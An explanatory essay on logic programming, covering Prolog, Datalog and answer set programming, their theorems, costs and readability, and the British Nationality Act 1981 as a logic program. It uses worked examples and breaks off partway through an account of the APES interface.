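# Logic programs as machine reasoning that people can inspect: strengths and costs

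## What a logic program is and what is claimed for it

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a machine derives conclusions. The programmer writes down what is true in some domain, such as who lives where or what a tax rule requires, and a general reasoning procedure works out what follows. Most other programs consist of instructions that the machine carries out in order. *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (Kowalski, 1988) describes the approach as using logic to represent knowledge and deduction to solve problems.

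The idea came out of a collaboration between Robert Kowalski, a logician in Edinburgh, and Alain Colmerauer, a computer scientist in Marseille who wanted to build a system that could answer questions in ordinary language. In *The Marseille-Edinburgh Connection*, Kowalski (2024) recalls four days of discussion in the summer of 1971, when they found that if they wrote a grammar as logical statements, a general theorem prover would act as a parser for it. During a longer visit in 1972, they saw that logic could also serve as a programming language. By the end of that summer, Colmerauer's group had a first version of Prolog (short for *programmation en logique*) and had used it to build a question-answering system. Kowalski also remembers the theorem provers of the late 1960s as "opaque and very inefficient", so using logic had not by itself made those systems easy to follow.

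Logic programming now has three main families of language. Prolog is a general-purpose programming language that answers a question by searching backwards from it for a proof. Datalog derives new facts from a store of facts and rules, and lacks Prolog's nested data structures. Barking Iguana's *Knowledge, Logic, and Constraints*, a programmer's guide, lists access control and code analysis among its uses. Answer set programming is for search problems, such as finding a fair staff rota that meets a list of requirements. Kowalski warned in 1988 that people use "Prolog" loosely for the whole field, and that claims about logic programming in general do not always hold for Prolog, or vice versa.

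### A program for parking permits

Suppose a town gives a parking permit to any resident who owns a car and is not barred, and an unpaid fine bars a person. With two inhabitants, Ana and Ben, the whole program takes seven lines:

```
resident(ana).                                           % 1
owns_car(ana).                                           % 2
resident(ben).                                           % 3
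owns_car(ben).                                           % 4
unpaid_fine(ben).                                        % 5

permit(X) :- resident(X), owns_car(X), not barred(X).    % 6
barred(X) :- unpaid_fine(X).                             % 7
```

Lines 1 to 5 are facts. Lines 6 and 7 are rules, in which the sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The part before the sign is the head, or conclusion, and the part after it is the body, or conditions. Words such as `resident` and `barred` are predicates, which name a property or a relation. `X` is a variable that stands for anyone, so line 7 covers every person with an unpaid fine, including people not yet entered in the program. A rule with at most one conclusion and no negated condition is a Horn clause, named after the logician Alfred Horn. Line 7 is a Horn clause, but line 6 isn't, because it contains `not`.

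A user puts a query to the program. The query `permit(ana)` asks whether Ana gets a permit. A Prolog system looks for a fact or rule whose head matches the query, finds line 6, sets `X` to `ana`, and then tries to prove the three conditions from left to right. The result is a tree:

```
permit(ana)                      line 6, with X = ana
├── resident(ana)                line 1
├── owns_car(ana)                line 2
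└── not barred(ana)              holds, because barred(ana) fails:
    └── barred(ana)              only line 7 could give it
        └── unpaid_fine(ana)     no line gives it
```

Anyone who has the program can check this tree line by line. Each line matches a fact, applies a rule to a named person, or records that something cannot be proved from the program. The last kind uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. It takes more work to check, because the reader must look through the whole program to confirm that nothing in it yields `unpaid_fine(ana)`.

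The same seven lines can answer other questions. The query `permit(X)` finds everyone who gets a permit, which here is only Ana. Ben meets the first two conditions, but lines 7 and 5 together prove that he is barred. Apt's tutorial *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog* lists this reuse as a characteristic of logic programming. For example, a standard three-argument program for joining two lists can also run in reverse to split one list into every possible pair of parts.

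Apt explains why by distinguishing two readings. On the declarative reading, line 6 is a statement about permits that is right or wrong whatever machine runs it. It can also be read procedurally, as a method for showing that someone gets a permit by establishing three conditions.

### Hard and soft reasoning

A town could also use a neural network trained on past cases to decide permits. The network might reach the same decisions, but its knowledge would be stored in many numerical weights, and nobody could point to the one that represents the rule on fines. To change how the network treats fines, the town would have to retrain it or find an indirect way to adjust it.

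A language model seems closer to a logic program, because it can write out its reasoning, as in "Ana lives in the town, owns a car and owes nothing, so she qualifies." A clerk can read that at least as easily as the proof tree. But English has no rule that fixes what may follow "so". The word can introduce a strict consequence, a sensible guess or a mistake, and the reader has to judge which.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems in which people and machines decide together, uses the terms "hard" and "soft" for this difference. A hard reasoning language is a formal language whose rules determine whether a conclusion follows from given statements. Soft reasoning draws conclusions by learned or weighted judgement, with no fixed rule for what follows, as a language model does in ordinary text. According to the survey, soft languages are more flexible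 but lack the theoretical properties of hard ones.

A language model's flexibility is very useful. For example, if a student lives in the town only during term, a language model can weigh her circumstances and offer an answer straight away. The permit program can't help until somebody decides whether to enter `resident` for her, so using it still requires judgement, but at the point when someone enters the facts.

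An early experiment showed that a language model can come close to matching formal reasoning. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated small random sets of facts and rules, used a logic-programming procedure to derive every consequence, and translated the results and the original facts and rules into simple English, with rules such as "Big people are rough". They then trained a language model to judge statements true or false from the English alone. Accuracy reached 99%, but it depended on the training questions. A model trained on questions that needed up to three steps of inference got 97.6% of the five-step questions right, while a model trained on no more than two steps got 37.2%. The formal procedure was right at every depth by construction, because it had supplied the answer key. Current language models are far stronger, but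 people still have to measure their accuracy case by case, since no definition of the language guarantees it.

Written reasoning may also not be what produced the answer. *Bongard problems* are visual puzzles that ask for the rule separating two sets of pictures. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model may state the rule "spirals versus non-spirals" and yet sort the pictures by some irrelevant cue. If the rule is an executable program and the machine sorts by running it, the stated rule is the one it used. The same paper found that ordinary language worked better for puzzles that called for high-level concepts, and that programs worked better for exact calculation.

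Checking an argument written in prose mechanically also takes preparation. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (2025) treats a proof in a logic program as a path from the starting statements to the goal. To compare a language model's prose with such a path, the researchers first had to match each statement in the program with a set of ordinary sentences that could express it. The permit program does not need this step, because its proofs are already in the language that defines them.

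A hard conclusion can still be withdrawn when new facts are added. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates deductive inference, which is either valid or invalid, from defeasible inference, which ranges from weak to strong and can be overturned by new knowledge. For example, a person who has seen parrots and eagles fly may conclude that birds fly, and then meet an ostrich. The survey's claim that formal languages fail at defeasible inference is too sweeping, as a program in *Answer Set Programming at a Glance* (Brewka, Eiter and Truszczyński, 2011) shows. It has the same form as the permit rules: a lamp is on if the power is on and nothing shows the lamp to be broken, and lightning breaks the lamp unless there is a lightning rod. If we add the fact that lightning struck, the program no longer concludes that the lamp is on. If we then add a lightning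 rod, it concludes again that the lamp is on. At each stage the program gives a definite yes or no based on its current rules and facts. These rules do not measure how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion.

### Four claims

Advocates and critics of logic programming make four testable claims: people can understand logic programs, people can edit them, the programs' conclusions carry guarantees, and producing the programs takes a lot of work.

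Apt argues that the declarative reading makes programs easier to understand and develop, since a person can reason about whether a program is correct without thinking about how the machine runs it. Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo (2021), in *Logical English for Legal Applications*, go further. They say people with no training in computing or logic can understand Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer translates into a logic program. In that style line 6 would read, "a person gets a permit if the person is a resident and the person owns a car and it is not the case that the person is barred." The paper supports the claim with worked examples, including the opening clause of the British Nationality Act, rather than tests on readers. Apt also cautions that Prolog programs written as pure statements of a problem are often inefficient, and that a programmer must understand how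 the machine works to fix this. The readable version of a program may therefore differ from the version that runs fast enough.

The claim about editing goes back at least to Kowalski (1979), who argued that programs would be easier to improve and modify if their text kept the logic of a problem apart from the control of the search. The permit program shows the attraction. If the town decides that a suspended driving licence should also bar a person, one new line does it:

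```
barred(X) :- licence_suspended(X).                       % 8
```

Line 6 stays the same, and every permit decision now takes suspended licences into account. Brewka and colleagues describe a larger case, a system that draws up work teams at the Italian seaport of Gioia Tauro and plans shifts for 130 employees within minutes. They credit part of its success to port staff who were not computer experts but could help get the rules right. This account comes from people in the field and doesn't compare the system with any other method. Clark and colleagues hope that rules in plain English will be just as easy to correct, so this advantage may not be unique to formal languages.

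Hard languages are set apart most clearly by the guarantees claimed for them. These are usually soundness, meaning that everything the machine derives follows from the program, and completeness, meaning that the machine can derive everything that follows. Both concern only how conclusions relate to the program, so neither ensures that the recorded facts are right. If a clerk forgets to record Ana's fine, the machine will reason without error and the town will still issue her a permit it should have refused.

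The fourth claim, the critics' main one, is that formalisation (putting text or expertise into a formal language) takes skill and time. Many advocates accept this. Punzi and colleagues grant that logic programs are readable but describe them as hand-made by experts, specific to one domain and costly to automate. Clark and colleagues call formal representation "a major obstacle" to a research programme they trace to 1959, when John McCarthy proposed a program that would reason from general knowledge. Problems can also arise when the program runs. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which favours combining logic with neural networks, notes that logic-based systems have difficulty representing large amounts of knowledge in a form they can process efficiently. Even Kowalski and colleagues expect that writing readable Logical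 English will remain difficult after editing tools improve.

### What "inspectable" can mean

Laura State's *Logic Programming for XAI* (2021) calls logic programming "inherently interpretable and verifiable". Such words, including "inspectable", can refer to three different abilities, and a person may have one without the others.

One is the ability to follow a single derivation, as with Ana's proof tree. An applicant wants this after a refusal, and it is where logic programs have the most obvious advantage. Kowalski helped the World Health Organization and UNICEF write logical rules for estimating how many infants in each country have been vaccinated when government figures and surveys disagree. The agencies have used the resulting Prolog program since 2010, and he reports that it also documents the grounds for each estimate in detail.

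Another is the ability to predict what the whole program will do, including in cases that nobody has tried. State draws a related line between local explanations, which concern one decision, and global ones, which concern a whole model. In her example of a bank, the loan applicant and the clerk need the former and the manager the latter. Reading every rule does not automatically give a person this ability, even when the program is tiny. Brewka and colleagues offer four lines, here in the notation of the permit program:

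```
high_salary :- employed, educated.
educated    :- high_salary.
employed    :- motivated.
motivated.
```

The machine derives only `motivated` and `employed`, although each line is easy to read and a casual reader might expect a motivated person to end up with a high salary. It cannot derive a high salary because high salary and education each require the other, and nothing else in the program establishes either. In a program of several thousand rules, such dependencies may run through parts that different people wrote years apart. Line 8 of the permit program creates a similar difficulty on a small scale, since it changes who gets a permit but a reader who looks only at the permit rule will see no difference.

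The remaining ability is to judge whether the rules are right. Suppose the town's by-law exempts people who have appealed against their fine. Line 7 is then wrong, although every derivation that uses it is valid, and someone who does not know the by-law cannot find the mistake by checking proof trees. The predicate names also have no meaning to the machine. If a programmer replaced `unpaid_fine` with `p17` throughout, the program would give the same answers about permits, but a town lawyer could no longer tell what line 7 was about. The names are there for human readers, and they can mislead them. A lawyer may take `resident` to mean a legal status when the clerk who enters the facts goes by postal address. Kowalski and his colleagues met this difficulty in practice in their work on computable insurance contracts. When a coded version of a contract exists alongside the original wording, somebody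 has to establish that the two have the same meaning. They therefore wrote the contract itself in a form of Logical English, so that the insurer, the customer and the machine all work from one text.

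## What the theorems guarantee and where they stop

The claim about guarantees is the easiest of the four to test, because the evidence is mathematical proof. Most of the basic theorems date from the 1970s and early 1980s. They give the strongest guarantees for programs made only of Horn clauses, and weaker ones when negation is added to the language. Some no longer hold when a Prolog system takes shortcuts to run faster.

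### The least model

Suppose that a is a parent of b, b of c, and c of d, and that two rules define what an ancestor is:

```
parent(a, b).
parent(b, c).
parent(c, d).

ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).                     % rule 1
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), ancestor(Y, Z).     % rule 2
```

Rule 1 makes every parent an ancestor. Under rule 2, a parent of a person's ancestor is also that person's ancestor. To find everything that follows from the facts and rules, a machine can start with an empty list and work in rounds. In each round it adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions were all on the list when the round began. Facts are rules without conditions, so they go on the list in the first round.

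| Round | New statements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `parent(a,b)`, `parent(b,c)`, `parent(c,d)` | 3 |
| 2 | `ancestor(a,b)`, `ancestor(b,c)`, `ancestor(c,d)` | 6 |
| 3 | `ancestor(a,c)`, `ancestor(b,d)` | 8 |
| 4 | `ancestor(a,d)` | 9 |
| 5 | none | 9 |

These nine statements are the program's least model. A model is a set of statements that includes every fact and, whenever it includes a rule's conditions, also includes the rule's conclusion. The ancestor program has many models. One is the set of all 32 statements that its four names and two predicates allow. Another is the nine statements plus `ancestor(a,a)`, because no rule stops a person from being their own ancestor. The least model is the one that every other model contains. The rounds arrive at it because they add only statements that follow from the facts and rules.

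Apt (1990), in *Logic Programming*, a handbook chapter that collects the main results of the field, writes a single round as an operator. For a program $P$ and a set of statements $I$,

$$T_P(I) = \{A : P \text{ has a rule instance } A \leftarrow B_1, \ldots, B_n \text{ with } B_1, \ldots, B_n \in I\}.$$

A rule instance is a rule with particular names in place of its variables. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski proved in 1976 that every Horn clause program has a least model, and that repeated rounds from the empty set build it:

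$$M_P = T_P(\emptyset) \cup T_P(T_P(\emptyset)) \cup \ldots$$

A fixpoint is a set of statements that another round leaves unchanged, like the nine statements in round five. The least model is the smallest fixpoint, so a Horn clause program has one set of consequences, whichever machine computes them.

### Soundness and completeness

Prolog works backward from a query to the facts. Given `ancestor(a,d)`, it applies rule 2 and tries to prove `parent(a,Y)` and `ancestor(Y,d)` for some `Y`. The soundness and completeness theorems connect this backward search with the least model.

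Keith Clark proved soundness for Horn clauses. Whenever the search succeeds, the query, with the values found for any variables, is a logical consequence of the program, meaning that it is true in every model of the program. This holds because each step of the search replaces a statement with the conditions of a rule that yields it, so the statement follows from the program if those conditions do. A successful search ends with no conditions left to prove, so the original query follows from the program.

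Completeness is the converse guarantee that if a statement follows from the program, some search proves it. Apt credits this theorem to Hill, and its proof uses the rounds. For example, `ancestor(a,d)` appeared in round four because `parent(a,b)` and `ancestor(b,d)` were already on the list. `ancestor(b,d)` in turn depends on conditions from earlier rounds, and tracing these back to the facts produces a proof. Hill also showed that a proof exists whichever condition the machine tries first. In *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*, Apt and van Emden used fixpoints to describe when a search succeeds, and also mathematically described the searches that fail after finitely many steps.

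Soundness helps an inspector when a conclusion looks wrong. Suppose a family historian knows that b is not an ancestor of d. The proof of `ancestor(b,d)` uses both rules and the facts `parent(b,c)` and `parent(c,d)`. Because the reasoning is sound, at least one of those four lines must be wrong. The error gives her no reason to doubt `parent(a,b)`. This matters more in a program with several thousand rules, because if a proof uses a dozen of them, an inspector only has to examine those dozen and the facts they draw on.

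Completeness is useful when people need to draw a conclusion from the absence of a proof. A security officer, for example, may want to know whether the rules and the staff list allow any visitor to open the server room. If the proof method is complete and no proof exists, then no chain of rules, however indirect, allows it. Without completeness, the method might just be too weak to find a proof.

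Apt describes a completeness theorem as a proof that the declarative and procedural readings of a program match. But the theorem sets no limit on how long the search for a proof may take.

### Adding rules and adding exceptions

Horn clause programs are monotonic, meaning that adding a fact or rule never removes a conclusion. Every old proof still works in the larger program because all the lines it uses remain. If we add `parent(d,e)` to the ancestor program, the least model grows from nine statements to fourteen, including the original nine.

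This helps anyone who maintains such a program, because they only need to check for unwanted new conclusions after adding a line and for lost conclusions after deleting one.

Monotonic reasoning from a Horn clause program can never establish that something is false. Apt gives the example of a program that lists fire, air, water and earth as elements and mud as "stuff". It doesn't follow logically that mud is not an element, though a reader would naturally conclude this. The set of all possible statements is a model of any Horn clause program, and in that model mud is an element. Apt also shows that switching to another monotonic method doesn't avoid the problem. If such a method derived "mud is not an element" from the program and somebody then added the fact that mud is an element, the method would have to keep its earlier conclusion, which would contradict the new fact.

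The town's parking rules need such negative conclusions, because a permit depends on a person not being barred. With Horn clauses alone, a clerk would have to enter a fact such as `cleared(ana)` for every resident in good standing. The permit program uses negation as failure instead, and so it isn't monotonic. In its original form Ana gets a permit. Now add one fact:

```
unpaid_fine(ana).                                        % 9
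```

The machine can now prove `barred(ana)`, so `not barred(ana)` fails and Ana loses her permit, even though no one deleted or changed an existing line. Anyone who reviews an addition to this program must therefore check for lost conclusions as well as new ones.

Negation as failure is more cautious than Raymond Reiter's closed world assumption, which treats every statement outside the least model as false. Reiter's rule never contradicts a Horn clause program, but for some programs no procedure can list all the statements it makes false. Clark's negation as failure counts a statement as false only if the search for a proof ends without finding one. The two rules differ on the one-line program `p :- p.` Its least model is empty, so Reiter's rule makes `p` false, but a Prolog system searching for a proof of `p` loops forever.

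Clark also explained what the negative answers follow from by reading each definition as "if and only if" instead of "if". On this reading, line 7 of the permit program means that a person is barred if they have an unpaid fine and not otherwise. From that stronger statement and a complete list of fines, it does follow that Ana was not barred before line 9 was added. Soundness still holds on this reading, but completeness holds only for restricted kinds of programs and queries.

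### Programs with more than one answer

Negation can also leave a program without a single set of conclusions. Brewka and colleagues illustrate this with two rules:

```
open   :- not closed.
closed :- not open.
```

Working in rounds doesn't help here, because neither rule can apply until the machine has determined what it will fail to derive. Answer set programming gets around this with a guess-and-check method devised by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz. The method guesses a set of true statements, then deletes every rule that contains `not` before a statement in the guess, since that condition fails. It removes the `not` conditions from the remaining rules, since they all hold. The result is a Horn clause program, which has a least model. If that least model is exactly the guess, the guess is a stable model, also called an answer set.

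| Guess | Program that remains | Its least model | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `open.` `closed.` | `open`, `closed` | no |
| `open` | `open.` | `open` | yes |
| `closed` | `closed.` | `closed` | yes |
| `open`, `closed` | no rules | nothing | no |

The program has two stable models, one in which the thing is open and one in which it is closed, and nothing in the rules favors either. Some programs, such as the single rule `p :- not p.`, have no stable model. If we guess that `p` is false, the rule makes it true, and if we guess that it is true, nothing supports it.

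The permit program has exactly one stable model, even though it uses negation. Whether a person is barred never depends on whether they have a permit, so the machine can work out who is barred first and then who has a permit. Any program whose negations can be layered like this has exactly one stable model. `open` and `closed` can't be layered because each depends on the absence of the other.

Having several stable models is useful in a search problem such as staff scheduling, where each model can be one acceptable rota. It is more awkward for a set of regulations, because two officials could each follow the rules correctly and reach opposite decisions. Solvers let a user ask whether a statement is true in every stable model, which Brewka and colleagues call cautious reasoning, or in at least one, which they call brave reasoning. In the two-rule program, `open` holds under brave reasoning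 but not under cautious reasoning. A report that "the program concludes `open`" is therefore incomplete unless it says which kind of reasoning was used.

### What more expressive languages cost

A guarantee that a proof exists is of little use if the machine never finds the proof. How long a search can take depends mainly on what people can write in the language.

Datalog is the safest of the three families in this respect. Ceri et al. (1989) describe its evaluation as computing a least fixpoint from the bottom up, as in the rounds above. Because Datalog has no function symbols, which build new terms out of old ones, its rules can only derive statements about names already in the program. That leaves a finite number of possible statements, and every round except the last adds at least one, so evaluation must stop.

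A similar count shows that the time grows only polynomially with the data. With $n$ people, the ancestor program has at most $2n^2$ possible statements, so it needs at most $2n^2 + 1$ rounds. Rule 2 has three variables, so there are $n^3$ instances to check in each round. Even a crude method therefore takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $n^5$, and real systems avoid most of the repeated work. The bound assumes that the rules stay the same while the data grow. The number of variables in a rule appears in the exponent, so a rule with ten variables could be very slow on a large database.

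Horn clauses with function symbols are far more powerful. The following program defines the natural numbers, with `s(X)` standing for the number after `X`:

```
number(zero).
number(s(X)) :- number(X).
```

Its least model is infinite, and each round adds one more number. Andréka and Németi proved that programs of this kind can compute any function that a computer can compute. As a result, for some programs, no procedure can determine in every case whether a given statement follows. The question is only semi-decidable, which means that a systematic search will eventually find a proof if the statement follows, but may go on for ever if it doesn't. Apt adds that for every query that follows from a program, there is some depth within which any search tree contains a proof. But no general method can calculate that depth from the query, so a user who has waited an hour can't tell whether to wait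 longer.

Answer set programs without variables lie between these two cases. A solver can always finish because the number of guesses is finite, but $n$ statements allow $2^n$ guesses. Checking one guess is fast, since it only requires deleting some rules and computing a least model. Deciding whether any stable model exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and an NP-complete problem is one in NP to which every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently. The problem becomes harder if rules may also have conclusions of the form "A or B". According to Brewka and colleagues, it is then roughly as hard as an NP-complete problem even for a machine that can solve ordinary NP-complete problems instantly.

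Variables add more work, because most answer set solvers first replace them with every suitable name. Brewka and colleagues describe a rule with one variable in its conclusion and $n$ others in its conditions. With only two names, the rule has $2^{n+1}$ instances. Just two of these matter, and a well-designed system can find them without writing out the rest, but this is not always possible.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

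Researchers used to say more about how hard NP-complete problems are. The best-known of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c > 0$. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Lance Fortnow sets out OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes

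$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent still grows with $n$, but eventually falls below any fixed fraction of it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another such algorithm, the core of which an internal Claude model found without human input.

The claim that 3-SAT requires exponential time in this sense is therefore no longer correct. NP-completeness is unaffected, because it concerns how problems translate into one another. The P versus NP question, whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, also remains open. The speed-up does not automatically carry over to other problems in NP. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. It may not help with answer set programs either, if translating them into 3-SAT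 adds many variables.

People who run solvers will see no difference for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, which practical solvers use.

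Worst-case theorems are a poor guide to everyday performance. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, note that SAT solvers often handle practical problems very efficiently, though some real instances still take exponential time. Answer set solvers use many of the same techniques, which helps to explain the speed of the shift planner at Gioia Tauro. Nobody can tell from the theorems whether a solver will be fast enough for a new application, so somebody has to try it on realistic data.

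### Where Prolog departs from the theory

The theorems describe an ideal search, and Prolog's search differs from it in ways that matter to anyone who reads the program. The completeness theorem guarantees that a successful path exists somewhere in the search tree. Prolog explores that tree depth first, trying rules in the order they appear and following each path to its end before trying another. If an earlier path is infinite, Prolog never reaches the successful one.

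Here are the ancestor rules again, in the opposite order and with a small change to rule 2:

```
ancestor(X, Z) :- ancestor(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
```

These describe families as correctly as the originals, and with the same three facts they have the same nine-statement least model. But a standard Prolog system cannot answer any query about ancestors with them. To prove `ancestor(a,d)`, it first tries to prove `ancestor(a,Y)`, which makes it use the same rule again, and so on until it runs out of memory. If we swap the two lines, Prolog finds that a is an ancestor of d, but it still runs forever on the false query `ancestor(d,a)`.

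The order in which the machine takes conditions can also affect whether the search ends. Apt's three-line program about paths in a graph has a finite search tree if the machine takes the left-hand condition first and an infinite one if it takes the right-hand condition first, though both trees contain a proof. Computing in rounds, as Datalog systems do, avoids these infinite searches. Some Prolog systems offer a mode called tabling, which stores earlier queries and prevents many of these searches.

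An endless loop at least produces no false answer. Leaving out the occurs check can. When Prolog matches a query with the head of a rule, it looks for values of the variables that make the two identical, a process called unification. The algorithm in Apt's chapter includes a test that rejects any match in which a variable would have to equal a larger expression containing that same variable. This test is the occurs check. Most Prolog systems skip it by default, because it takes time and rarely makes a difference. But consider a program with one fact, which states that every number is less than the next:

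```
less(X, s(X)).
```

The query `less(N,N)` tests whether any number is less than itself. It matches the fact only if `N` equals `s(N)`. The occurs check rejects this match, so the answer is no. Without the check, Prolog accepts the match and answers yes, although the least model contains no such statement. The soundness theorem assumes correct unification, so it does not cover Prolog without the check. Programmers who know they need the check can usually switch it on or use a special predicate that includes it.

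Negation brings a trap that affects even the permit program. Suppose somebody moves the last condition of the permit rule to the front:

```
permit(X) :- not barred(X), resident(X), owns_car(X).
```

In logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference, but it can change Prolog's answer. If the rule in the original seven lines is reordered to put `not barred(X)` first, the query `permit(ana)` still gives the right answer. But when a user asks `permit(X)`, to find everyone who gets a permit, Prolog tests `not barred(X)` before `X` has a value. It looks for any barred person and finds Ben, so the condition fails and Prolog reports that nobody gets a permit. In the original order, the first two conditions pick out a particular resident before Prolog reaches the negation, and the query correctly finds Ana.

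A lawyer who reads these two versions of the rule would be right to say that they mean the same thing. To predict what Prolog will do with them, she also needs to know how it searches. This weakens the argument from readability more for Prolog than for Datalog and answer set programming, where the order of rules and conditions does not change the answers.

### Checking the proof instead of the solver

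Solvers are large programs, and the code that makes them fast can contain mistakes. People who rely on a solver's conclusions don't necessarily have to trust all of that code. They can require the solver to output a proof and pass it to a separate, much smaller program that only checks proofs. For `ancestor(a,d)` the proof takes six lines:

```
1  parent(c,d)       fact
2  ancestor(c,d)     rule 1, from line 1
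3  parent(b,c)       fact
4  ancestor(b,d)     rule 2, from lines 3 and 2
5  parent(a,b)       fact
6  ancestor(a,d)     rule 2, from lines 5 and 4
```

For each line, the checker confirms that the statement is either a fact in the program or follows from earlier lines by the named rule, with particular names in place of the variables. It doesn't search, so it contains none of the solver's search shortcuts. A programmer could write it in a page or two of code, and another person could read all of it.

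The checker would also reject the false answer that some number is less than itself. To prove it, the solver would have to supply an actual number `n` for which `less(n,n)` and `less(n,s(n))` are the same expression, and no such number exists. With a correct checker, a faulty solver can still miss answers or waste time, but it can't get a false conclusion accepted as proved.

This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Even for Horn clauses with function symbols, where no procedure can decide every query, a machine can always decide whether a given text is a valid proof. Apt treats this ability to check proofs as a basic requirement, since nobody could implement a method of reasoning without it.

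Negative conclusions such as `not barred(ana)` need longer certificates, because the certificate must show that every possible way of deriving `barred(ana)` fails. This is easy when the search tree is small. In answer set programming, a checker can quickly test a proposed stable model by the method described above. If the solver reports that no stable model exists, the certificate must justify ruling out every guess. Solvers can record their reasoning, but the record may be enormous, and no known method always keeps it short.

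The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis relied on the same division of labour, on a much larger scale. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a formal language also used for machine-checked proofs about software. A relatively small program can check Lean proofs, so readers could trust the result without trusting the AI models that found it. They still had to make sure that the formal theorem expressed the intended result. Szeider examined the statement that OpenAI had reported as verified and found that it did, though with a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. No proof checker can do this, because it requires comparing a formula with what people mean by it.

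### True premises

The same gap exists even in small logic programs. If a, b, c and d are water pipes, `parent` can mean "feeds directly into" and `ancestor` can mean "lies upstream of". The nine conclusions and their proofs stay the same, so soundness can't depend on whether b is really the parent of c.

Suppose b is not c's parent, and the program includes `parent(b,c)` only because a registrar mixed up two files. Five of the nine statements in the least model depend on `parent(b,c)`: the fact itself and four of the six statements about ancestors. A proof checker will accept all five. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the program with the birth records.

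Negation as failure makes this harder because it adds premises that nobody has written down. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, observes that it supplies the "only if" half of every definition, whether or not the author intended it. The town wrote that an unpaid fine bars a person. Negation as failure adds the premises that nothing else does and that the list of fines is complete. Some laws make such a claim themselves, as the British Nationality Act does when it states that nobody can be a Commonwealth citizen "otherwise than under this Act". Where a text has no such clause, Kowalski suggests that programmers should have to declare a definition complete before the machine may apply negation as failure to it. An inspector could then question that declaration, but she would still have to ask the office that collects the fines whether the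 list is complete.

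## How one statute became a logic program

The British Nationality Act 1981 created several new classes of citizenship and came into force on 1 January 1983. That summer Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, spent two months translating about 50 of the act's 73 pages into logic, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) presents the work as an experiment to test whether the logic behind Prolog suits legislation.

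The team chose a favourable statute. The act consists mostly of definitions, depends little on other laws, and was so new that no court had yet interpreted it. Because Parliament had already written the rules down, the team also largely avoided the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty of turning people's expertise into formal rules. The pages Sadri left out mostly amend other acts, create offences or leave decisions to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge.

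The full translation has about 500 rules, too many for the team's computers. By December 1983, the team had about 150 rules running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. These rules covered how people acquire citizenship, and the team tried them on a limited number of real and invented people. In 1986 the team still had not moved the full set to a larger machine, so the evidence that the program works comes from less than a third of its rules.

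### Section 1(1) and its rule

Section 1(1) concerns children born in the United Kingdom to a parent who is a citizen or is settled there. Each phrase has a counterpart in the program, shown here in the notation of the permit example:

| Section 1(1) | Program |
|---|---|
| "A person born in the United Kingdom" | `born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, Date)` |
| "after commencement" | `on_or_after_commencement(Date)` |
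| "shall be a British citizen" | `acquires_citizenship(X, Date, sect_1_1)` |
| "if at the time of birth his father or mother is" | `parent(Z, X)` |
| "a British citizen; or" | `british_citizen(Z, Date)` |
| "settled in the United Kingdom" | `settled_in_uk(Z, Date)` |

Put together, these make one rule for the section and two for the parents, since the "or" needs a rule for each alternative:

```
acquires_citizenship(X, Date, sect_1_1) :-
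    born_in_uk(X),
    born_on(X, Date),
    on_or_after_commencement(Date),
    qualifying_parent(X, Date).

qualifying_parent(X, Date) :- parent(Z, X), british_citizen(Z, Date).
qualifying_parent(X, Date) :- parent(Z, X), settled_in_uk(Z, Date).
```

The published rules have the same structure but read more like English, with conditions such as "x was born in the U.K."

Sadri's first version of the rule concluded only that a person is a British citizen. But section 1(3) lets some children register as citizens later if they did not qualify under sections 1(1) or 1(2). Applying it requires knowing under which section a person became a citizen, and when, so she added both to the conclusion. Later sections also made her change how the rules treated parents. Under section 50(9) a man is the father only of his legitimate children, but under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents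 marry. A man can therefore become a child's father, in the act's sense, years after the birth. Sadri had to replace "is a parent of" with "is a parent of, on a given date" in every rule that used it. The rules above leave out this change.

Sergot and colleagues admit that programmers would normally regard this trial and error as bad practice. They argue that it's unavoidable here because a programmer can rigorously derive a program from a formal specification, but nobody can derive the specification itself that way. They compare the process to choosing axioms in mathematics.

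### Asking why and how

People used the program through APES, software that prompts the user for missing facts and explains its conclusions. In the published example, a user wants to know whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. In response to prompts, the user enters Peter's date of birth, 3 May 1983, and confirms that he has not since died and that he was born in the UK. When APES prompts for his father's name, the user types "why" instead.

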